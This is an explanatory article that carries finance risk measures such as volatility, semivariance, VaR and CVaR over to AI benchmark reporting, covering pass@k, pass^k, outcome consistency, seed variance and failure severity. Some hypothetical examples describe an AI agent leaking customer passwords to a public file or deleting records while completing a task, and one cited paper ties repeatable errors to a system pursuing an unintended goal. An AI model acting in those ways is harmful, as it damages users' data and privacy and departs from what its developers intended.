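# Average score and spread in AI evaluation reports, and what they say about worst-case risk

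## What does volatility measure, and what does it leave out?

AI developers and outside testers usually compare systems by their average score on a set of test tasks. The average does not show how widely individual results vary or how bad the worst ones are. These are separate properties, although people often treat a measure of spread as a measure of bad outcomes. Investors who compare funds by average return lack the same two pieces of information. Finance has worked on both problems since the 1950s and has settled terms for them.

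### Returns and their scatter

A return is the gain or loss on an investment over some period, as a percentage of its value at the start. If 100 dollars becomes 106 dollars in a year, the return is 6 percent. The mean return is the average of the possible returns, each weighted by its probability.

In finance, volatility is the standard deviation of returns, which is the square root of their variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the possible returns from the mean, weighted in the same way as the mean. Taking the square root converts the result back to percentage points, which makes it easier to compare with the returns.

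Suppose Fund 1 returns 4, 6 or 8 percent in a year, each equally likely. The mean is 6. The distances from the mean are −2, 0 and 2, and their squares are 4, 0 and 4. The average of the squares, called the variance, is about 2.7, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.6. Fund 2 returns −24, 6 or 36 percent, also equally likely. Its mean is also 6, but the squares are 900, 0 and 900, so the variance is 600 and the standard deviation is about 24.5. An investor who saw only the two means would see no difference between the funds.

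Squaring removes the sign, so a return far above the mean adds as much to volatility as a return equally far below it. *Volatility* (Estrada, 2026) gives the example of the software company Oracle, whose shares had an annual volatility of 91.7 percent over 1995–2004. Most of that came from 1999, when the shares returned 289.8 percent. Volatility also doesn't show whether an investment is gaining or losing value. A fund that loses exactly 1 percent every month has zero volatility, the same as a fund that gains exactly 1 percent every month.

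This is not a problem for Funds 1 and 2. Their returns are symmetric around the mean, so the fund with more scatter also has the worse bad year. That relationship doesn't hold for two other funds. Fund 3 loses 84 percent one year in ten and gains 16 percent in the other years. Fund 4 gains 96 percent one year in ten and loses 4 percent in the other years.

| | Possible yearly returns (percent) | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst year |
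|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund 1 | 4, 6 or 8, equally likely | 6 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Fund 2 | −24, 6 or 36, equally likely | 6 | 24.5 | −24 |
| Fund 3 | −84 (one in ten) or 16 (nine in ten) | 6 | 30 | −84 |
| Fund 4 | 96 (one in ten) or −4 (nine in ten) | 6 | 30 | −4 |

Fund 3's returns lie 90 points below the 6 percent mean or 10 points above it, so the variance is 0.1 × 8,100 + 0.9 × 100 = 900. Fund 4's returns lie 90 points above the same mean or 10 points below it, with the same probabilities, so its variance is also 900. In a bad year, 10,000 dollars shrinks to 1,600 in Fund 3 but only to 9,600 in Fund 4, and no one could tell the funds apart from their mean and standard deviation. Ranking funds by volatility can even put the safer one last, since Fund 2 is less volatile than Fund 4 but has a much worse bad year.

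### Why finance added measures of the bad side alone

Pairing mean with variance goes back to *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952), which founded modern portfolio theory. The paper addresses diversification rather than worst-case losses. An investor who cared only about expected return would put everything into the security with the highest expected return. Markowitz rejected that rule because sensible investors spread their money. His replacement treats expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable, so among portfolios with the same expected return, the investor prefers the one with the lowest variance. Variance suits this purpose because a portfolio's variance depends on how its securities move together. Sixty railway stocks make a poorly diversified portfolio, since railways tend to do badly at the same time.

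Markowitz called variance a measure of dispersion and did not claim that it described the whole distribution. Near the end of the paper, he introduced the third moment, the average cubed difference from the mean. Cubing keeps the sign of each difference, so the third moment does separate the mirror-image funds, with a value of −72,000 for Fund 3 and +72,000 for Fund 4. Markowitz connected it with a taste for gambling and suggested that institutions that avoid gambling could reasonably use mean and variance alone.

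In a 1959 book Markowitz took up a more direct remedy, semivariance. *Avoiding the Downside* (Markowitz, Starer and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the average squared distance from the mean, with returns above the mean counted as zero. (An investor can also measure from another reference point, such as a return of zero.) For symmetrical returns, semivariance is half the variance, so it adds no information. Fund 2, for example, has a variance of 600 and a semivariance of 300. But semivariance does distinguish the two lopsided funds. Funds 3 and 4 both have a variance of 900, but Fund 3's semivariance is 810 and Fund 4's is 90.

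Variance became the standard measure even though Markowitz conceded in his 1959 book that analyses based on semivariance tend to produce better portfolios. He named cost, convenience and familiarity among the reasons to use variance, though computing cost is no longer much of a reason. In his 1990 Nobel prize lecture, which Estrada quotes, Markowitz said that semivariance "seems more plausible than variance as a measure of risk".

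Semivariance still does not measure how much a bank or pension fund could lose, which is what it is likely to want to know. Value at risk, or VaR, is one such measure. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999; *Journal of Risk*, 2000) defines it using a probability level, commonly 90, 95 or 99 percent. The 90 percent VaR is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 90 percent chance of not exceeding.

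By 90 percent VaR, Fund 3 is a safer investment than its mirror image, Fund 4. Fund 3 gains 16 percent in nine years out of ten, so its VaR is −16 (a negative loss is a gain), while Fund 4's is 4. Fund 3's 84 percent loss lies just past the cut-off, and VaR does not depend on the size of losses past the cut-off. At the 95 percent level, Fund 3's VaR rises from −16 to 84.

For simplicity, analysts often assume that returns follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. They can then calculate VaR from the mean and a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. For both funds, this gives a 90 percent VaR of about a 32 percent loss, which neither fund can produce.

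VaR can also make diversification, which Markowitz set out to explain, look harmful. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that the VaR of two portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. If an investor splits money equally between two funds that both behave like Fund 3 but crash independently, there is an 81 percent chance that neither crashes, an 18 percent chance that exactly one does (for a combined loss of 34), and a 1 percent chance that both do. The 90 percent VaR of the mixture is therefore a loss of 34, compared with a gain of 16 for either fund alone.

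Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, corrects both faults. It is the average loss in a fixed fraction of the worst cases, which at the 90 percent level is the worst tenth, so it accounts for the size of extreme losses. Fund 3's worst tenth consists entirely of the crash, so its CVaR is a loss of 84 percent. Fund 4's worst tenth is an ordinary year, so its CVaR is a loss of 4 percent. CVaR also reflects the benefit of diversification, since it falls from 84 percent for Fund 3 alone to 39 percent for the half-and-half mixture of two Fund 3s.

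Rockafellar and Uryasev did not invent this quantity, which already had several names. Their contribution was a way to compute it without finding VaR first. Write L for the loss and β for the probability level, choose any trial amount *a*, and calculate

$$F(a) = a + \frac{1}{1-\beta} \times \text{average of } \max(L - a,\ 0).$$

The lowest value of F is the CVaR, and the smallest *a* that attains it is the VaR. For Fund 3 at β = 0.9, every *a* from −16 to 84 gives F = 84, so minimizing F gives both a CVaR of 84 and a VaR of −16. When an analyst represents the future as a list of scenarios, finding the portfolio with the lowest CVaR becomes a linear programming problem, which computers solve routinely. The original derivation assumed that losses vary smoothly. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to losses that come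 in jumps, such as those of Funds 3 and 4.

The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, eventually also replaced VaR in its market-risk rules with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR. It did so to capture "tail risk", the risk from the rare, extreme end of a distribution. *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, the later revision of those rules, keeps expected shortfall.

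CVaR still depends on a choice of fraction. Fund 3's average loss is 34 percent over the worst fifth of years but 4 percent over the worst half, the same as Fund 4's. A CVaR figure without its fraction is close to meaningless. Small fractions also leave few data points to average, since the worst tenth of five years of monthly returns is only six numbers.

### When volatility is good enough

Funds 3 and 4 are artificial, and there is good reason to think real markets seldom look like them. Estrada used monthly returns to rank 47 national stock markets and 65 industries by volatility, and then by seven measures of downside risk alone. The average rank correlation between volatility and the other measures was 0.86, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. This suggests that an investor who ranks stock markets by volatility will also get the order of downside risk mostly right.

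Volatility had a correlation of 0.97 with the square root of semivariance (measured from a return of zero), but only 0.79 with the worst single month and 0.71 with the largest fall from a peak to the following low, two measures that matter to anyone concerned with the worst case. One of the seven correlations, the 0.99 with VaR, was high by construction because Estrada calculated VaR from the mean and standard deviation, assuming a normal distribution. Without VaR, the average correlation is still about 0.84, so the main finding holds.

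Every item in the sample was also a whole portfolio of stocks, and pooling many companies tends to average out lopsided returns like Oracle's. Rockafellar and Uryasev show mathematically that if losses follow a normal distribution and the investor has to accept the minimum permitted return, then minimising variance, VaR or CVaR leads to the same portfolio. So volatility can stand in for downside risk where the distribution is regular and roughly symmetrical. Someone has to check that first, because there is no general reason to assume it for AI systems.

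### From returns to scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the results. For example, it might contain several hundred programming problems, each with tests that a correct program passes. The score is the mark a system gets under that rule, on one task or on the whole set. A run is a system's complete attempt at a task or benchmark.

Two runs of the same system on the same task can end differently. A language model typically produces text piece by piece, picking each piece partly at random from likely candidates, and an early difference can change the rest of the attempt. Some test environments also vary at random, for example in the layout of a simulated room. A seed is a number that fixes such random choices in a run, in a test environment or in a model's training. Testers reuse a seed to try to reproduce a result, and change it to find out how much of the result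 was luck.

With these terms, the finance vocabulary carries over fairly directly. A run's score corresponds to a year's return, the mean score over all tasks and runs to the mean return, and the spread of scores around that mean to volatility. The average score in the worst tenth of runs corresponds to CVaR, except that testers normally report it as a low score rather than a loss. Unlike the returns of the four funds, scores vary from task to task as well as from run to run, so a figure for spread means little unless the tester says which results went into it.

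The comparison has a more basic limit. When Fund 3 loses 84 percent, its holders lose that share of their money, so the return measures the harm directly. A benchmark score measures whatever the marking rule rewards, which need not be related to harm. For example, a system might have to tidy up a customer database, under a rule that only checks whether the database ends up tidy. A run that stops early with an error message and leaves the data untouched scores zero, and so does a run that deletes half the records. A run that finishes the job but also copies the customers' passwords into a public file gets full marks. The worst tenth of scores would then include the harmless failure and leave out the leak.

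## How can two AI systems have the same average score and fail differently?

Suppose three systems take a benchmark of 100 tasks, each scored pass or fail. System A has an 80 percent chance of solving each task on every attempt. System B always solves 80 of the tasks and never solves the other 20. System C always solves 60 tasks and has a 50 percent chance of solving each of the other 40, so it solves 60 + 20 = 80 on average. All three have a mean score of 80 percent, so they would tie on a leaderboard.

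Two systems with the same average score can differ in their per-task success rate (*p*), the probability that a system solves a given task on one attempt. System A has a *p* of 0.8 on every task, while System B's is 1 or 0 and System C's is 1 or 0.5, depending on the task. One run of the benchmark isn't enough to measure these rates, because it gives a single pass or fail per task. Systems A and B could both finish with 80 passes and 20 failures. A tester would need at least a second run to see that System B fails the same 20 tasks again while System A mostly fails different ones.

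### Why the mean determines the total spread

Funds 1 and 2 had the same mean return but very different spreads. This can't happen with pass/fail scores, because the mean determines the total variance. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, squaring the scores doesn't change them, so the mean score over all tasks and runs, *m*, is also the mean squared score. The variance is the mean squared score minus the square of the mean, which gives *m* − *m*², or *m*(1 − *m*). Any system with a mean of 0.8 therefore has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

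Systems can still differ in how this total divides into two parts. Repeated attempts at one task have variance *p*(1 − *p*), by the same argument, and the average of this over all tasks is the run-to-run variance. The between-task variance is the variance of the rates *p* themselves. The two always add up to the total:

$$m(1-m) = \text{average of } p(1-p) + \text{variance of } p.$$

The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is *m* minus the average of *p*², and the variance of *p* is the average of *p*² minus *m*². Adding the two cancels the average of *p*² and leaves *m* − *m*².

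System A has the same rate on every task, so all 0.16 of its variance is run-to-run. System B always gets the same result when it repeats a task, so all 0.16 is between-task. For System C, the 40 uncertain tasks each have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the 60 certain ones have none, so the run-to-run variance is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The remaining 0.06 is between-task.

This is an example of the law of total variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the law to language models and calls the two parts prediction noise, which comes from differences between attempts at the same question, and data noise, which comes from differences between questions. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a benchmark on understanding short programs, at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next piece of text. Most of the noise was data noise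 at the low temperature and prediction noise at the high one, while the total stayed about the same. The law doesn't guarantee a constant total for the difference between two models' scores, so this is an empirical finding.

### Where the comparison with funds fails and where it returns

The comparison with funds fails for a single pass/fail attempt. Someone with one randomly chosen task has an 80 percent chance of success whether they use System A, B or C, and the three systems cannot differ in a second property, as funds can in volatility.

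When tasks earn partial credit, systems with the same mean can have different spreads. If scores on each task can range from 0 to 100, a system with a mean of 80 might score exactly 80 every time (a standard deviation of 0), or score 100 four times in five and 0 otherwise (a standard deviation of 40). Two systems can also have the same mean and standard deviation but different worst results, as in lopsided cases like Funds 3 and 4. Suppose one system scores 85 four times in five and 60 otherwise, while another scores 75 four times in five and 100 otherwise. Both have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, but the average of the worst fifth of results is 60 for the first and 75 for the second.

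The systems also differ under repeated use, but their ranking depends on what people repeat. In the first case, a tester reruns the same 100 tasks. If attempts at different tasks don't affect each other, their variances add. The number of tasks that System A solves then has a variance of 100 × 0.16 = 16 and a standard deviation of 4.0. System C's variance is 40 × 0.25 = 10, for a standard deviation of about 3.2, and System B solves exactly 80 tasks every time.

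An office might instead pick one of the 100 tasks at random and give it to the system 100 times. System A still succeeds about 80 times, with a standard deviation of 4. System B succeeds on all 100 attempts with probability 0.8 and on none with probability 0.2, so its standard deviation is 40. System C's is about 25. System B therefore has the largest spread for the office, although it had none for the tester. Its repeated attempts all fail together, which is the problem Markowitz saw in a portfolio of sixty railway stocks.

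### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

Two common measures summarize repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* succeed. Both are averaged over tasks. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where tests can pick out a successful attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a customer-service system has to get the same request right every time.

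For one task, pass^k is *p*ᵏ and pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With eight attempts, System A's pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, and its pass@8 is 1 − 0.2⁸, or 1.00 to two decimals. System B scores 0.80 on both because repeating a task never changes its result. Each of System C's 40 uncertain tasks almost never passes all eight attempts but almost always passes at least one, so the system's pass^8 is 0.60 and its pass@8 is nearly 1.00.

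Raising the mean score to the eighth power, which gives 0.17 for all three systems, is correct only for System A because it assumes that every task is equally hard. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of DeepSWE-preview, a language model tuned for programming, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The model solved 34.4 percent on a single attempt. If every problem were equally hard, pass@5 would be about 88 percent and pass^5 about 0.5 percent. If the model behaved like System B, both would be 34.4 percent. The actual values were 52.9 and 15.5 percent, so the model lay between the two. It could usually solve some problems and rarely solve others, and luck also played a large part.

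Testers have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. Suppose a system solves a task in *c* of *n* runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an estimator of pass@k that is unbiased, meaning correct on average, and *τ-bench* has a counterpart for pass^k:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

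The bracket with *n* above *k* counts the ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, so the pass^k formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run passed. With 5 passes in 10 runs, pass^2 is 10/45, or 0.22, and pass@2 is 0.78. Plugging in the observed rate of 0.5 instead gives 0.25 for pass^2 and 0.75 for pass@2, which overstates how reliable the system is and understates what retrying could achieve.

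### A real pair of systems

Two current models come close to Systems A and B. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking. In each task, a system talks to a simulated customer and edits a database. A run passes only if the database is exactly right at the end. They ran each model 20 times on every task.

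| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved in some runs | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks solved in no run | 147 | 31 |
| pass@20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| pass^20 | 46.9% | 17.6% |

The mean scores differ by less than one point, but someone who needs a task done correctly every time would much prefer GPT-6 Astra, and someone who can retry and recognise a good result would prefer Kimi-K3. Both models have a total variance of about 0.24. Under the identity, the standard errors that Li and colleagues report, which measure the uncertainty of each mean, imply that run-to-run variance makes up about 14 percent of the total for GPT-6 Astra and about half for Kimi-K3.

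Li and colleagues computed pass^20 from observed pass rates, so a task with 19 passes in 20 counts as 0.36 of a success instead of zero. The two models passed 45.6 and 13.4 percent of tasks in all 20 runs, which is a wider relative gap than the pass^20 figures show. The simulated customer also words its replies differently from run to run, so not all the variation comes from the models. A model that fails a task 20 times may still be able to do it, since a system with a 10 percent chance of passing each attempt would fail 20 times in a row about 12 percent of the time.

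### Outcome consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called outcome consistency for how repeatable the results of an agent are, where an agent is a system that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a database. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the system's chance of passing the task. A task the system always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task it has an even chance of passing contributes 0. System A therefore gets 0.6² = 0.36, System B gets 1, and System C gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

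Multiplying out the square gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), so outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the run-to-run variance. It doesn't measure whether the consistent results are good, so a system that fails every task every time gets a perfect 1.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Run-to-run variance | 0.16 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Between-task variance | 0 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
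| Standard deviation when the same tasks are rerun (points) | 4.0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| pass^8 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| pass@8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 | 0.60 |

Outcome consistency is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. Run-to-run variance can't exceed the total variance, *m*(1 − *m*), so a system with a mean of 80 percent can't have an outcome consistency below 0.36, and one with a mean of 95 percent can't fall below 0.81. A better system can therefore look more consistent simply because its results have less room to vary. The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, as in the paper, the formula would give System A about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, since a task with a rate of 0.8 often passes all five times, and with one run per task it would give every system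 a 1.

### Is a fixed blind spot riskier than scattered failures?

The case for System B is that people can work around its failures. Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can target their debugging and deploy with guardrails when a system fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when it fails on different tasks each time. Suppose, for example, that a company runs the benchmark once and then withholds every task that the system failed. System B will solve all of the remaining tasks. System A will still fail one in five, because the tasks it failed were no harder than the rest. System C will improve only to 87.5 percent, because about 20 of the tasks still in use are uncertain ones that it passed by luck.

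However, a company can withhold only the tasks it can recognise. A benchmark identifies 20 tasks, but customers will bring new ones. If System B's failures share a visible feature, such as involving two currencies, the company can route such requests to a person. If nobody can say what the failures have in common, a new request might be one that System B gets wrong, and then every customer who makes that request gets the same wrong result.

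*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, which repeats, and variance, which changes from attempt to attempt. This split measures distance from the correct result, whereas the identity above measures distance from the mean score. In the squared-error form that the paper uses for programming tasks, the error on one pass/fail test is (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Variance makes up 80 percent of System A's error, none of System B's and half of System C's. The paper associates errors dominated by bias with a system that consistently pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and errors dominated by variance with industrial accidents. On that view, System B's failures are more worrying, although a blind spot may also come from a missing skill, and pass/fail results can't be used to distinguish a missing skill from an unintended goal.

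System A's failures often disappear on a second try. If someone notices each failure and tries again, its success rate rises from 80 percent to 96 percent with two attempts and 99.2 percent with three. System B stays at 80 percent no matter how often it repeats the same attempt. New information might help with failures that persist across retries. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) let agents retry failed desktop tasks up to five times. The success rate of one model, Kimi 2.5, rose from 51 to 62 percent with plain retries and to 73 percent when a simulated user explained what had gone wrong.

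All of this depends on noticing the failure, which is often hard. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed runs from 12 models. In 67 percent of them, the system had changed the database, ended the conversation normally and received no error message from its last tool. A supervisor who looked only for those signs would have mistaken these runs for successes.

Retrying with a weak checker can even increase the number of wrong results delivered. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result but also accepts a wrong one half the time, independently on each attempt. After one attempt per task, Systems A and B both deliver 80 correct results and 10 wrong ones on average, with 10 rejected. If each system instead retries until the checker accepts a result, System A delivers about 89 correct results and 11 wrong ones. System B delivers 80 correct and 20 wrong, because it keeps retrying the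 tasks it can't solve until the checker accepts a wrong result, so the 10 failures that would have been caught now go undetected.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in practice. They had models write up to 200 solutions to each of several short programming problems, used an incomplete set of tests to decide which solutions to accept, and then looked for mistakes with a fuller set. When they applied a penalty for each wrong program that was accepted, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even with free computing. With a weak model and a high penalty, it could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. The models are old by now, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age. The problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be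 wrong.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. Testers can ensure this by resetting the database between attempts, but a company can't do the same after its system refunds the wrong customer, so pass@k overstates what retrying would achieve there.

System A is therefore the better choice for work where failures are easy to spot and undo, such as drafting code that a good set of tests will check. Where failures go unnoticed or do lasting damage, System A's advantage mostly disappears, and System B is safer as long as someone can recognise the tasks it can't do.

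### How bad a failure is

So far every failure has counted the same. Two more systems, D and E, both fail in 20 of every 100 runs. System D's failures are formatting errors that take two minutes each to correct. When System E fails, it deletes records that take ten hours to rebuild. Over 100 runs, users spend 40 minutes repairing System D's failures and 200 hours repairing System E's.

Pass/fail scores can't show how these two systems' failures differ, because both kinds of failure score zero, as in the customer-database example. Both systems have a mean of 0.8 and a total variance of 0.16. If they also have the same success rate on every task, their run-to-run spread, pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency are identical too, and more runs won't reveal a difference. To distinguish the systems, a tester has to record what happened in each failure.

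Rabanser and colleagues give a similar example of two file-management agents that are both 80 percent accurate, but one misnames folders and the other permanently deletes shared documents. They propose measuring the frequency and severity of violations separately. A language model checks each run against a list of rules, such as a ban on destructive operations, and rates the severity of any violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One metric is the share of tasks without a violation, and another is 1 minus the average weight among tasks with a violation.

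Rabanser and colleagues also combine violation frequency and severity into a safety score, which is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity. Like an average, this score can be the same for systems that fail differently. A system with low-severity violations in 4 percent of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does a system with high-severity violations in 1 percent of tasks. The weights make one serious violation equal to four minor ones, but one of System E's deletions takes as long to repair as 300 of System D's formatting errors. Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would hide rare but catastrophic harm. The same reasoning applies to the safety score itself, so the separate figures for frequency and severity are more useful than their product.

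## How much does a score change when the same test is run again?

System A's 80 percent chance of solving each task is a simplification. In a real system, randomness has four sources: the sampling of the model's output, rounding in the computers that run the model, the test environment's responses, and the model's training. Repeating a test on the same model includes all of these except training.

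### Where the variation comes from

The software that runs a language model draws each token, a word or part of a word, at random. At temperature 1, it follows the probabilities that the model calculates. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one. Each token affects the probabilities of later tokens, so once two runs differ, they tend to keep diverging. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same software problem. For DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1, the median pair first differed at the fifth token, about 0.5 percent of the way through the run.

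Runs can differ even at temperature 0, which in theory should make them identical. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. A computer that kept only three significant digits would get 1,000 for 1,000 + 4 + 4 if it added from left to right, but 1,010 if it added the two 4s first. On a real server, the order can depend on the hardware, how the software splits the work among processors, and how many requests are handled together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, temperature 0 delayed the median first difference between DeepSWE-preview's runs from the 5th token to the 56th, but didn't prevent the runs from diverging.

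One such divergence determined whether a run succeeded. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 tried to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Their first 93 tokens were the same. At the 94th, one run started looking for a particular piece of code, while the other started checking the source code in general. The first run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and solved the problem. The runs diverged before either had used a tool, so the test environment can't have caused the difference.

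The environment also adds variation when a page loads slowly, a program times out or a simulated customer words a reply differently. Testers can start each run from the same state and with the same random seed for the environment, but timing is harder to control.

A seed typically fixes the random starting values of the parameters adjusted in training and the order of the training examples. Two models trained with different seeds can therefore end up with different parameters and give different answers, even if the method and data are the same. This variation doesn't affect someone who uses one released model, but it matters to anyone who claims that a training method raises scores or expects a retrained model to behave like the old one.

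### Ten runs of the same coding benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs from all causes combined, except retraining. They tested three models in each of two scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and submits its answers). They ran each combination at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers recommend, which makes 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on the benchmark's 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

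The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations, in points, were as follows.

| | nano-agent scaffold, recommended temperature | nano-agent scaffold, temperature 0 | R2E-Gym scaffold, recommended temperature | R2E-Gym scaffold, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
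| Devstral-2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, the standard deviation is above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, but this is true of only three of the six temperature-0 configurations. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of six comparisons and lower in none. Temperature 0 clearly failed to make the scores repeatable, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so these comparisons don't establish that it makes scores less stable. If the measured standard deviation is 1.5, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7.

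We can also use these figures to estimate how much of a model's variance is run-to-run. If attempts at different problems don't affect each other, the variance of a benchmark score across reruns is the run-to-run variance divided by the number of tasks. DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation of 1.5 points in R2E-Gym at the recommended temperature therefore implies a run-to-run variance of about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, roughly half of its total variance of 0.23. Under the same assumption, the standard deviation of a 500-task score can't exceed about 2.2 points, because the variance of a pass/fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), can't exceed 0.25.

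Even so, a developer who reports a two-point improvement from one run of each system may be reporting luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference between two systems, then

$$\text{runs per system} \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each system and a 1-point difference takes 36.

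### Single long tasks

Scores on one task can vary much more than an average over 500 tasks, because no other task offsets a bad run. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 106 office jobs in real business software. Most jobs took more than 100 steps, and models earned partial credit for each checkpoint they reached. One job was to process an employee's expense claim across three programs. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 on it in three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. On another job, involving a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68.

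Shi and colleagues restored the software to the same state before every run, so they attribute the differences to the models' early decisions, such as which program to open first or whether to retry a failed step. A model that spends 50 steps on a dead end may not have enough steps left to recover. They picked these jobs to illustrate the problem, so such large differences may not be typical. Across the whole benchmark, taking the best of three runs on each job raised the average score by about 8 points for the four models they tested repeatedly.

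Results vary more from run to run on longer tasks, but only up to a point. Suppose a system passes each checkpoint 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, and needs all of them to succeed. With one checkpoint, the run-to-run variance is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. With 12 checkpoints, the system succeeds 54 percent of the time, and the variance is close to its maximum of 0.25. With 60 checkpoints, it succeeds about 5 percent of the time, and the variance falls back to 0.04 because almost every run fails.

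### Training the same model again

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained an open model from Alibaba to reason in Greek, then repeated the training twice with only the seed changed. On 1,000 Greek questions, at temperature 0, the three resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst models was larger than any effect of training data or method they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. By their calculation, confirming even the largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 training runs for each setup they compared.

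Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the variation between training runs as roughly twice the sampling error, which is the uncertainty from using these 1,000 questions and not others. They put the sampling error at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95 percent interval, as such figures usually are, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the ratio is closer to 2.5. Three training runs are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, since the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation between runs is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even the low end is above 1.7, so the random seed probably mattered more than the choice of questions.

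Much of the drop may have come from formatting. The low-scoring version left out the requested answer line on 41 percent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the other two. All three versions reasoned in Greek with equal consistency.

Retraining doesn't always change scores so much. *DASH* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, reports standard deviations of only 0.30 to 1.30 points across four training seeds. Its score for each problem is an average over 12 answers, which removes most of the luck in a single answer.

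A steady average score doesn't guarantee that other properties are steady. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines the share of inputs for which a tester can prove that no small change will alter a network's answer. This share had a standard deviation of 28.8 percent across ten training seeds. The paper cites a 2021 experiment by Picard in which an image classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percent across 50 seeds. The two experiments measured different networks, so they don't show steady accuracy and varying robustness in the same model, but they are a good reason to measure robustness again after retraining, even if the average score hasn't changed.

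### Tests where reruns barely matter

In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) tested models on images and video, mostly from fixed cameras in places such as warehouses and roads. They ran one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, three times with different seeds. The standard deviation across runs was below 0.5 points on all five kinds of task they repeated. On video questions it was 0.09 points, about the effect of changing one answer out of 1,195.

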